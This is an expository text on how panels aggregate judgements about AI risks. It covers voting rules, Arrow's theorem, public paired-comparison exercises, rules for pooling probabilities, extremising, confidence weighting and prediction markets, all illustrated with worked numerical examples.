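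The Borda count fails it too. Suppose the organisers add "autonomous weapons" to the list and every member ranks it directly below weapons. Places now earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Weapons gains a point from all 100 members and rises from 95 to 195. Disinformation gains a point only from the 65 members who prefer it to weapons and rises from 125 to 190, so adding a near-duplicate has put weapons in first place. In a plurality vote, by contrast, splitting a danger into several items tends to divide its votes among them. An organiser who wanted weapons to do well would therefore need to know the voting rule before deciding how many weapons items to list.

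Head-to-head majorities do satisfy independence, since each contest involves only two risks. They fail to produce a consistent order every time, because majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose the panel divides like this:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | misalignment | disinformation | weapons |
| 33 | disinformation | weapons | misalignment |
| 33 | weapons | misalignment | disinformation |

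Misalignment beats disinformation by 67 to 33, disinformation beats weapons by 67 to 33, and weapons beats misalignment by 66 to 34. Whichever risk the group puts first, about two thirds of the members would rank another above it. If the organisers hold the votes one after another and drop each loser, the risk that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

If every possible ranking were equally common, about 9% of large panels ranking three risks would have no pairwise-majority winner, and about 49% of those ranking ten. Real opinions have more structure, which can prevent cycles. For example, a cycle can't occur among three risks if nobody puts a particular one last, as with disinformation in the original example. More generally, there is always a winner (apart from ties) if members agree on how to order the risks along a line, say from present harms to distant ones,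 and each prefers the risks closest to their own position on it. Debates about AI partly follow such a line, but concentration of power and environmental damage are hard to place on it.

A voting rule that fails one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem for some sets of rankings may work perfectly well for the set a panel hands in, so people go too far when they take the theorem to mean that group rankings are arbitrary. Organisers can check this by deleting each risk in turn and recomputing the order of the rest. If the leading risks keep their order, the failure of independence does little practical harm. If organisers collected rankings and not just picks, they can also count the head-to-head contests and look for a cycle.

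### Why ratings escape, and what they need

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Ratings contain more information, and averaging them satisfies all four conditions once the conditions are adapted to ratings. The difference between the averages for weapons and misalignment depends only on the ratings of those two risks. Averages also can't produce a cycle in which weapons rank above misalignment, misalignment above a third risk, and that third risk above weapons.

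In exchange, ratings have to mean the same thing to different people. If one member's step from 3 to 4 stands for ten times as much harm as another's, averaging their ratings combines unlike quantities. Giving each member a precise personal scale doesn't solve this, because the panel still has to match one person's scale to another's. Using the median requires only that members agree on what each level means. Probabilities have a natural common unit, so comparability is mainly a problem for ratings of severity or concern.

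Members also have to keep their ratings the same when the list changes. If they save the top rating for the worst risk on the list, adding a terrible one will lower the ratings of the others, and irrelevant options will matter again. Two YouGov polls offer some reassurance. In the first, of 20,810 US adults, YouGov asked about concern over AI without asking about other causes of extinction, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. In the later poll, of 1,000 people, it added eight other causes and changed the questions that came before, and the figure was again 46%. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out, but there is no sign that the longer list lowered concern about AI.

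### Voting strategically

In the original example, the 25 members who put disinformation first get their least favourite result under plurality voting. They could prevent it by voting for weapons. This would be strategic voting, which means misreporting one's view to get a result one prefers. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that members can sometimes gain by voting strategically under any rule that chooses one winner from rankings, if at least three options can win and no single member always decides the result.

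A few people can change a close result by ranking strategically. After the organisers add autonomous weapons, weapons leads the Borda count by 195 to 190. If three of disinformation's 25 supporters move weapons from second place to last, weapons drops to 189 and disinformation wins. This can also backfire. In the original three-way count, if 23 of weapons' supporters move disinformation to last place to hurt its chances, misalignment wins, which is the result they like least.

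Averaging ratings gives members an even more direct incentive to exaggerate. A member who would honestly rate two risks 4 and 3 has more influence on their order by rating them 5 and 1. Using the median instead of the average limits the effect of such exaggeration.

It's hard to know how often panels on AI risk face strategic voting. An expert answering an anonymous survey may have little to gain from it, but one whose research funding depends on the ranking does stand to gain. Strategic voters also need to know how others will vote, and members of a Delphi study get roughly that information between rounds. Organisers can reduce the temptation by collecting final rankings before they show any totals, but members then lose whatever they would have learned from the totals.

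### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is designed to measure strength of feeling while still forcing a choice. Each member receives a fixed number of credits, and casting n votes for a risk uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a member can cast ten votes for one risk, eight for one and six for another, or five for each of four risks.

Because the cost is the square of the number of votes, each extra vote costs more than the last. The first costs one credit, the second three and the tenth 19. Someone who cares twice as much about one risk as another should buy votes for it until the last one costs about twice as much as the last vote for the other risk, which means buying about twice as many. If every vote cost one credit, the best plan would often be to spend everything on a single risk.

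Experiments give quadratic voting some support. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues published two randomised experiments comparing it with an ordinary rating scale. If people had enough credits, their quadratic votes matched their behaviour with money at stake more closely than their ratings did. Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting on Californians' views of four ballot propositions. It let minorities with strong feelings win some contests and gave higher estimated welfare than majority voting. But a simpler scheme, which gives people a few extra votes to use where they care most, did at least as well. Neither team studied unprecedented disasters, where members may be unsure how much they care.

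Quadratic voting keeps some weaknesses of other forced choices. Everyone gets the same budget, so a member who is terrified of AI and one who finds it mildly troubling have equal influence. The result also depends on how the organisers divide the list. A member who spends 100 credits on weapons casts ten votes, but if the organisers split weapons into three items, the same credits buy about 5.8 votes for each, or 17 in total. Members can also gain by trading. If two people care about different risks and each spends 100 credits on their own, each risk gets ten votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between both risks, each risk gets about 14.

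### The public exercise with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to have the public set priorities through paired comparisons. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population, answered a question about what they most wanted to ensure to make AI safe for the public. They chose between two possible answers at a time and could add their own. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond.

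Organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the pool, and participants wrote the other 44. Participants wrote all of the top five. The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, with a warning about relying too heavily on them. A call for sufficient regulation ranked second, and a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI run wild ranked last.

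The Collective Intelligence Project describes its score as the ratio of wins to losses, but the top score of 67 almost certainly means that the statement won about 67% of its contests, or two for every loss, not 67 for every loss. If each statement meets every other equally often, this percentage is the statement's Borda count as a share of the maximum possible. In the 100-member example, disinformation would win 62.5% of its contests, and its 125 Borda points are 62.5% of the possible 200.

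Such a score therefore depends on which other statements are in the pool, and it can't show whether people care about any of them. A statement that everyone mildly prefers to the alternatives gets the same score as one that everyone considers vital. The exercise is good evidence that participants preferred statements favouring regulation to statements opposing it. It is weaker evidence for the organisers' conclusion that people "categorically reject" a "Wild West" approach, because choosing between two statements doesn't show how strongly anyone rejects the other one.

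The order near the top is also uncertain. First and fifth place differ by only four points, 67 to 63. If each participant had cast 20 votes, every statement would have appeared in about 290 contests, and chance alone would typically separate two equally popular statements by about four points. Wording adds more noise, as a statement about AI not spreading misinformation came eighth while one about AI not being a tool for disinformation came 35th.

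*AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), published by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting platform, takes the fact that participants wrote all of the top five statements as proof that the public expanded the experts' agenda. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 0.3%, so something probably favoured the participants' statements, but it may have been their broad wording rather than new ideas. The organisers wrote their statements to suggest specific tests for AI models, such as whether a model pretends to be human. Participants wrote broader ones, including "That it is used to help (not hurt) people", which hardly anyone would vote against. The statement in third place covered fact-checking, hate speech, violence and harmful questions, so a voter who cared about any of these had a reason to choose it.

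Participants' statements also joined the pool later, so they probably appeared in fewer contests, which makes very high and very low scores more likely. An analyst could test these explanations by having a new group compare the top participant statements with equally broad ones written by the organisers, with both sets entering the pool at the same time.

The ranking of categories also depended on how the organisers combined scores. They sorted the statements into 15 groups and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance took the top three places, and the organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. Misuse came fourth, although the organisers' own examples of misuse statements include those ranked third, fourth and fifth overall. Misuse had 19 statements, and the lower-scoring ones pulled down its average, while oversight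 and understanding had only five each. Ranking each group by its best statements would have made misuse look much stronger.

Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI. The company agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer definition, but in its published response it didn't commit to following the ranking.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) cite the Collective Intelligence Project's assemblies and argue that the public should have a say at many points in the development of an AI system, including the choice of data and training objectives. They propose using conditions like Arrow's to judge how well each procedure responds to people's preferences, but they don't test any procedure. They say a group should first decide whether anyone should build the system at all. The 2023 exercise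 left that question out, and a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI was removed on the grounds that the moderators could not act on it.

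## Pooling probabilities and scores into one number

A panel that gives probabilities avoids the cycles and split votes that can occur with rankings. Someone still has to combine the answers into one number, and estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. When estimates differ that much, the choice of pooling rule can determine which risk comes first.

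### Four pooling rules

Suppose five members put the chance of an AI catastrophe, risk A, at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. All five put another disaster, risk B, at 2%.

Besides the mean and the median, organisers can use a trimmed mean, which drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest, or the geometric mean of odds. For a panel of n members, the geometric mean of odds converts the probabilities into odds and multiplies them instead of adding:

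pooled odds = (odds of member 1 × odds of member 2 × … × odds of member n)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

| Rule | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | 2% | A |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | 2.03% | 2% | A, barely |
| Median | 1% | 2% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 2% | B |

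A single answer of 40% keeps the mean at 8% or above, whatever the other four members answer. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to the least worried member's answer. If that member had answered 0.01% instead of 0.0001%, the geometric mean would have risen from 0.32% to 0.81%, while the mean would hardly have changed.

Each rule makes sense under a different assumption about why members disagree. The mean is exactly right if the organisers believe that one of the five has the right picture of AI but have no idea which one, because each answer then has a one in five chance of being correct. The median suits a panel whose answers scatter around the truth but include a few slips or exaggerations. The trimmed mean also limits the effect of such errors and uses more of the answers, but it is a poor choice if the member at the end of the range knows something the others don't. The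 geometric mean of odds suits errors that multiply, so that a member is as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, doubt that random error explains much of the disagreement between forecasters. The usual argument for averaging probabilities or log-odds rests on the assumption that every forecaster observes one true probability with some random error, as if they all applied the same procedure to the same data and made small mistakes. That doesn't describe people who disagree about AI because they start from different views of how the world changes. It seems more accurate to treat their answers as rival models, and doing so favours the mean.

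The choice of pooling method also depends on which mistakes the organisers mind most. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards forecasters once the outcome is known. The quadratic rule penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that the mean corresponds to the quadratic rule and the geometric mean of odds to the logarithmic one. They treat choosing between the rules as a value judgement about whether 1% and 0.1% are nearly the same or very different.

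The two scoring rules treat errors in small probabilities very differently. Under the quadratic rule, answering 50% when the right figure is 40% is about 120 times as serious as answering 1% when the right figure is 0.1%. Under the logarithmic rule, it is only three times as serious. A group that ranks risks by expected deaths has some reason to prefer the quadratic rule, since the first error misstates the expected deaths from extinction by 800 million and the second by about 70 million. A group that mainly wants to get the order of magnitude right has reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

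Published results don't always state the pooling rule prominently. The finding that 18 of the 24 risks in the Delphi study have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is based on means, as the chart from the MIT AI Risk Initiative states. If 80 members of a panel say 3% and 20 say 48%, the mean is 12% but the median is 3%. Since the Delphi panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, fewer than 18 risks would probably reach 10% by the median.

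### The XPT forecasts under three rules

Individual forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) show how much the pooling rule matters with real answers. The table pools about 160 forecasts for each cause of extinction, after converting each person's probability of extinction by 2100 into a constant yearly risk. The natural causes exclude pathogens.

| Yearly extinction risk | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes | AI compared with nuclear war |
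|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 0.0084% | 6 times |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0013% | 0.00006% | 10 times |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.0009% | 0.00005% | 6 times |

AI stays well ahead of nuclear war under all three pooling rules, but the size of each estimate depends on the rule. For both risks, the mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. Someone who took the AI figure from a report that used the geometric mean of odds, and the nuclear figure from one that used the mean, would conclude that nuclear war was nearly four times as likely as AI to cause extinction.

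The gap between nuclear war and natural causes depends more on which average is used. Nuclear war is about 20 times as likely by the median, but only 2.5 times as likely by the mean. The highest forecast for natural causes was 0.885% a year, or a 50% chance by 2100. Removing that one forecast would cut the mean by about 70%, from 0.0084% to about 0.0025%. Organisers who publish a mean should check how far it drops when they remove the highest forecast.

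A pooled figure also needs a range. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects repeated forecasts about AI, roughly half of the total variation came from experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. If that total is a variance, a range based only on a typical expert's own uncertainty would need to be about 1.4 times as wide to reflect both sources.

### Answers of exactly zero

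Seven of the 163 XPT forecasts for AI extinction were exactly zero, as were ten of the 161 for nuclear war. Counting the AI zeros would lower the mean only slightly, from 0.120% to about 0.115%. But a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other members answered.

The figures in the table leave out the zeros. This is convenient, but it removes some of the most sceptical answers and so raises the pooled risk. Superforecasters gave six of the seven AI zeros and eight of the ten nuclear ones.

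The alternative is to replace each zero with a very small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If the organisers use a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the geometric mean of odds for AI is 0.0046%. If they use the lowest AI forecast above zero, about 1 in 8 trillion, it is 0.0023%. AI is still between five and eight times as likely as nuclear war by this measure, so the choice doesn't change the order here, though it could if two risks were closer together.

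Members who enter zero probably mean "too small to bother with" more often than "impossible". Organisers can get a usable answer by having the form reject zero and asking for the smallest chance the member would defend. If they prefer to set a floor, they should choose it before they see the forecasts, since choosing it afterwards would let them influence the result.

### Pushing the pool away from the middle

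Every rule so far gives an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so the odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3.

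Now two forecasters each say 2/3. If both watched the same flip, the pooled answer should be 2/3. If each watched a different flip of the same coin, they have seen two heads between them, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the pooled answer should be 4/5. The forecasts are identical either way, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast further from the middle to allow for separate evidence. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

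extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

With a = 2, the coin forecasters' odds of 2 become 4, which is correct if they saw different flips. Satopää and colleagues cite earlier work in which extremising improved forecasts of international events. Extremising helps because an average of well-calibrated forecasts is usually too cautious. Each forecaster is cautious because they lack the evidence that the others have.

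For rare events, this method can move the pooled probability in the wrong direction. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in those who have it. A positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, raises the odds tenfold again, which brings the probability to about 9%. But two doctors who had each seen only one of the results would both say 1%, and squaring their pooled odds would give about 0.01%. The formula treats 1% as evidence against the disease, although the rise from 0.1% to 1% reflects strong evidence for it.

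In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% one, even though 40% is closer to 50%.

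An AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate. If two panel members each arrive at 1% from separate evidence, the pooled estimate depends on where they started. It should be about 9% if both started at 0.1%, and about 0.2% if both started at 5%. A panel that wants to extremise would have to ask members for their starting estimates, which many of them may not know.

Shared evidence further weakens the case for extremising. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the more evidence forecasters share, the less their average should be extremised, and that sometimes it should instead be moved towards the base rate. The case for extremising is therefore stronger for a panel that mixes engineers, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts than for a panel of AI specialists, whose reading overlaps. Neyman warns that treating overlapping evidence as independent leads to overreaction.

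Raising the pooled odds of every risk to the same power leaves their order unchanged, but adjusting for differences in evidence can change it. Suppose two members each put an AI-designed pandemic at 1%, based on separate evidence, and a power-grid attack at 2%, because both read the same report. If the base rate for each risk is 0.1%, the pooled estimate should rise to about 9% for the pandemic and stay at 2% for the attack.

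Success on ordinary questions is weak evidence for which of these adjustments to use for catastrophes. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on algorithms' forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars, where thousands of known outcomes show how much to adjust. No panel has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A method can also score well under the quadratic rule while being wrong by a factor of ten about every event below 1%. For an AI panel, it is safer to publish the pooled forecasts without extremising and treat any extremised version as a test of how much the assumptions matter.

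### Averaging before or after the other sums

Organisers often multiply probability by severity, and the result depends on whether they average members' estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose one member thinks an AI-related accident has a 90% chance of happening and would cost $1 billion, while another thinks it has a 10% chance and would cost $9 billion. Each member's expected loss is $0.9 billion, so multiplying first and then averaging gives $0.9 billion. Averaging first gives a 50% probability and a $5 billion cost, which multiply to $2.5 billion, nearly three times either member's expected loss.

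This can reverse a ranking. If both members give another risk a 50% chance of costing $4 billion, each expects a $2 billion loss from it and considers it a larger risk than the accident. But multiplying the averages ranks the accident first, at $2.5 billion to $2 billion.

The error disappears if members' probabilities and costs are unrelated. Multiplying the averages overstates a risk when the members who think it more likely also think it milder. This happens when members picture different events under one heading. For example, a member who takes "cyberattack" to mean ransomware will give a high probability and a low cost, while one who pictures a national blackout will give a low probability and a very high cost. Multiplying the averages understates a risk when the more worried members give higher figures for both. If one member answers 90% and $9 billion and the other answers 10% and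 $1 billion, their expected losses average $4.1 billion, but multiplying the averages still gives $2.5 billion.

The remedy is to multiply each member's two answers and pool the products, which requires both answers from the same person. The promise score of O'Brien and colleagues was a product of averages, and at least one respondent had rated their top area on only one of the two measures.

Converting between time periods raises the same issue. Suppose one member puts the yearly risk of extinction at 0.01% and another puts it at 3%. Averaging these and compounding the result over 78 years gives a 69% chance by 2100. Converting each answer first and then averaging gives 46%. Turning the yearly XPT means in the table above back into totals for the century would likewise overstate the average of what forecasters said, although the medians convert almost exactly.

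The mean of a group's probabilities can also depend on whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two members put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 20%, and both then accept a finding that multiplies the odds by ten. If the organisers update the mean of 10.5%, they get 54%, but if the members update first, the mean of their new estimates is 40%. The geometric mean of odds gives 33% in either order, which is one of the main arguments for using it.

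The mean works better when organisers split or merge items. Suppose one member gives a 1% chance to a cyber catastrophe and 9% to a biological one, another gives the reverse, and the two can't both happen. Both members put the total at 10%. The mean gives 5% for each, which keeps the total at 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.1% for each, or 6.1% in total, so under that rule, splitting a danger into separate items lowers its total probability when members disagree about which form is most likely. Neyman and Roughgarden note that, with more than two outcomes, only linear pooling (a plain or weighted mean) both respects unanimity and bases the group's figure for an event solely on members' figures for that event.

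### The discursive dilemma

The order of operations also matters when a group pools yes-or-no judgements. Suppose three members agree that AI-designed pandemics should be the top priority if and only if AI will be able to design a pandemic pathogen by 2030 and safeguards will fail to prevent its misuse.

| | AI will be able to design one | Safeguards will fail | Top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
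| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no rule can accept every consistent set of answers, treat all members and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent group view.

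The problem remains when members give probabilities. Suppose "yes" in the two premise columns means 90% and "no" means 10%, and each member's figure for the second premise assumes that the first is true. Multiplying each member's two figures gives 81%, 9% and 9%, so the median conclusion is 9%. But the median for each premise is 90%, and multiplying those medians gives 81%. The gap is smaller with means, where the mean conclusion is 33% and the product of the premise means is 40%.

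Pooling the premises makes sense when different members are expert on different steps. Machine learning researchers can estimate what AI will be able to do, and biosecurity specialists can estimate whether safeguards will hold. This method also lets readers see the group's reasons. If each member has thought through the whole chain, it makes sense to pool the conclusions instead, because that keeps the links between each member's answers. The organisers should choose the method before they see the answers, because otherwise anyone who wanted the pandemic to rank high could pick the one that gives 81%.

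### Whose answers count for more

All four pooling rules can give some members more weight than others. With weights that add up to 1, a weighted mean multiplies each answer by that member's weight and adds the results. The geometric mean of odds raises each member's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results.

When every forecaster has equal weight, each group's weight is proportional to the number of its members the organisers invite. Inviting twice as many superforecasters to the XPT would probably have moved the combined median for AI-caused extinction from nearer the AI experts' 3% towards the superforecasters' 0.38%, even if nobody had changed their mind. Organisers can pool each group separately and publish both figures, as the tournament did, or decide openly how much each group should count.

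Some panels weight answers by how confident members say they are. The Clark Center, which polls economists and is part of the University of Chicago's business school, publishes its results both with and without such weights. In its *AI and Productivity Growth*, 39 economists on the European panel said whether AI would substantially raise income growth in the US and Western Europe, and rated their confidence on a scale that goes up to 10. Adding up the published answers gives these shares.

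| Answer | Economists | Share of economists | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 17 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Uncertain | 21 | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 2.6% | 5.1% |

The weights hardly changed the main result, but they doubled the share of the one dissenter, Nicholas Bloom, who gave a confidence of 10. The effect could be much larger on a question where many people were very sure of opposite answers. In the five-member example, suppose the members who said 0.0001% and 40% have a confidence of 10 and the others have 4. Weighting by confidence then raises the mean from 9.2% to 13.3% but lowers the geometric mean of odds from 0.32% to 0.19%, so the panel looks more worried under one rule and less worried under the other.

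Confidence scores also seem to measure different things in different answers. Costas Meghir answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, presumably meaning that nobody can know yet. Christian Leuz agreed with the statement but gave a confidence of only 2 because the size of the effect was hard to estimate. On a second question, Leuz answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 5 to express reasonable certainty that the answer is unknown. Because a score can reflect confidence in a claim or confidence that the answer is unknown, using it as a weight is a poor guide to who is likely to be right.

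Readers often see only the weighted result. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of a US panel of economists, weighted by confidence, were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment, and fewer than 10% agreed that it would. It doesn't give the unweighted shares, so readers can't tell how many economists gave each answer.

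Past accuracy is a better basis for weights where forecasters have a track record. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that an organiser can adjust the weights after each question resolves and do almost as well as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The upper bound on the average shortfall per question shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A panel whose only question resolves in 2100 can't use this method, because it has no earlier results to learn from.

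Organisers can weight forecasters by their accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collects forecasts that anyone can check in 2030, such as AI's share of US electricity use, which the median expert put at 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave of the same project, in which participants estimated the chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. An analyst could weight these catastrophe forecasts by each participant's accuracy on the earlier questions. This assumes that skill at forecasting things like electricity use carries over to catastrophes, which nobody has been able to test, so the weighted result is worth publishing beside the equally weighted one. If different risks come first in the two results, the order depends on that untested assumption.

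## Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

In a prediction market, participants decide how much their answers count by how much money they stake, whereas under the usual pooling rules the organisers decide. Markets have a good record on elections but suit many AI risks badly. A contract on human extinction can't pay its buyers, and a contract on the loss of privacy has no agreed test for when to pay. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Some of these methods reward people for guessing what others will say, which can differ from what they believe themselves.

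### From a price to a probability

A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 if an AI-assisted cyberattack kills 1,000 people by 2030, and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance at 15% expects the contract to pay 15 cents on average, so buying it for 10 cents looks profitable. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would rather sell at that price. The price moves until buyers want as many contracts as sellers offer. If it settles at 10 cents, people read that price as a 10% probability.

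Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what a prediction market's price reveals about traders' beliefs. In the model, traders have limited budgets and care only about expected profit, so they bet their whole budget whenever the price differs from their own estimate.

Take 100 traders with $100 each. Ten of them put the chance of a disaster at 50%, and the other 90 put it at 1%. At any price between 1 and 50 cents, the ten buy and the 90 sell. Selling amounts to buying the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the disaster doesn't happen and costs $1 minus the price. At a price of p dollars, the buyers can afford 1,000 / p contracts and the sellers can cover 9,000 / (1 − p). These are equal when

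1,000 / p = 9,000 / (1 − p), which gives p = 0.10

The price settles at 10%, although the mean belief is 5.9% and the median is 1%. In this model, the price equals the share of the money held by people who think the probability of the disaster is higher than the price. It would be 10% whether the ten worried traders put the probability at 11% or 99%, so a price of 10% is compatible with any mean belief between 1% and 19%.

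This can change a ranking. Call this disaster risk A, and suppose all 100 traders put risk B at 7%.

| | Price in Manski's model | Mean belief | Median belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | 5.9% | 1% |
| Risk B | 7% | 7% | 7% |

A ranks first by market price, while B ranks first by both the mean and the median. If the ten worried traders had $200 each, the price of A would rise to 18% without anyone changing their mind. In a vote, the extra money would not change the result.

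Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that most people don't stake everything they own. If traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is a standard way to model caution, each trader's stake grows in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the mean belief weighted by wealth, which is 5.9% for risk A, so B would come first. Under other assumptions about caution, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the mean when beliefs were only moderately spread out.

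They also used data from the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. The mean belief that fitted both figures was close to 55% under every set of assumptions they tried.

Market prices are harder to read as mean beliefs when the question is about AI catastrophes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the largest gaps between price and mean belief near 0% and 100%. Small errors also matter more when the probability is small. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that their result may not hold when beliefs form two separate clusters, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, where the concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptical group's was 0.1%.

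Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's argument a red herring, because supporters of prediction markets claim only that the price predicts the event well, regardless of how it relates to average beliefs. That reply is fair where markets have a record of accurate prices, but they have no such record for unprecedented disasters.

### How accurate are they?

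Prediction markets have a good record on elections. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time.

In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities directly and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Forecasters don't need a trading partner, and wealth gives them no extra influence. *Research Summary Prediction Polling* reports that the best method of the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament funded by US intelligence, was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts on 200 questions. This measure is a weak guide to forecasts of rare disasters, since it treats 51% and 99% alike and would have counted a daily 49% forecast of human extinction as correct every time.

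Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared prediction markets with polls in which forecasters stated probabilities, using more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for overcaution. A panel that can combine forecasts this way has little reason to set up a market.

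Markets also tend to overprice long shots. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) found that bets on American racehorses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked on average, while bets on the favourite lost 5.5%. Manski mentions an earlier study of racetrack betting that used the same equation as his model and suggested that the equation might explain this bias. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that more cautious traders could produce the opposite bias, so an analyst can't tell from theory alone how to correct a price.

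Overpricing an unlikely disaster can change which risk ranks first by expected loss. Suppose one disaster would cause $1 trillion in losses and has a true probability of 1%, while another would cause $100 billion in losses and has a true probability of 20%. Their expected losses are $10 billion and $20 billion, so the second should rank first. If a prediction market prices the first at 3% and the second correctly, a group using those prices would calculate an expected loss of $30 billion for the first and rank it above the second.

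Tournament prizes can push estimates of rare events toward zero. If only the top scorer wins and a disaster has a 1% chance, someone who reports 0% beats everyone who honestly reports 1%, unless the disaster happens. Paying every forecaster according to their own score avoids this, but then forecasters who report different small probabilities are paid almost the same amount.

Many AI questions attract few traders. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* is a play-money market on a question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May 2026 it apparently had five traders, who had traded about 800 units of the site's currency. Their trades implied a midpoint between 20% and 25% of work hours, near the panel's median forecast of 18%. That agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the market's page shows the panel's forecasts and traders could have copied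 them.

Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) pushed the prices of 817 prediction markets up or down at random and could still detect the effect 60 days later, although it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Requiring traders to bet real money doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. Rothschild and Sethi report that one trader lost nearly $4 million backing Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade before the 2012 US election, possibly to make the race look closer than it was.

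Defenders of prediction markets usually argue that a manipulated price offers easy profits to anyone who corrects it. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some traders had an incentive to push the price up, but the others allowed for this and the price stayed about as accurate as it was without manipulation. An AI company that wanted to make its products look safe would find it easier to manipulate a market where traders can't profit from correcting the price.

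### Risks without a useful price

Buyers can't profit from holding a contract that predicts an AI system will kill everyone, because it expires worthless if the prediction is wrong and nobody is left to collect if it is right. The price should therefore be close to zero however likely buyers think extinction is. People may still trade such contracts for fun or to make a point, particularly with play money, but those prices don't come from traders seeking profit.

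Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, but the bet can pay the worried side first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky values money now and money later equally, these terms break even at a 50% chance of extinction. But the terms also match a 13-year loan at an interest rate of 5.5% above inflation, so someone who could borrow only at that rate might accept them while believing that extinction is impossible. Accepting the bet therefore reflects some mixture of a forecast and a need for cash.

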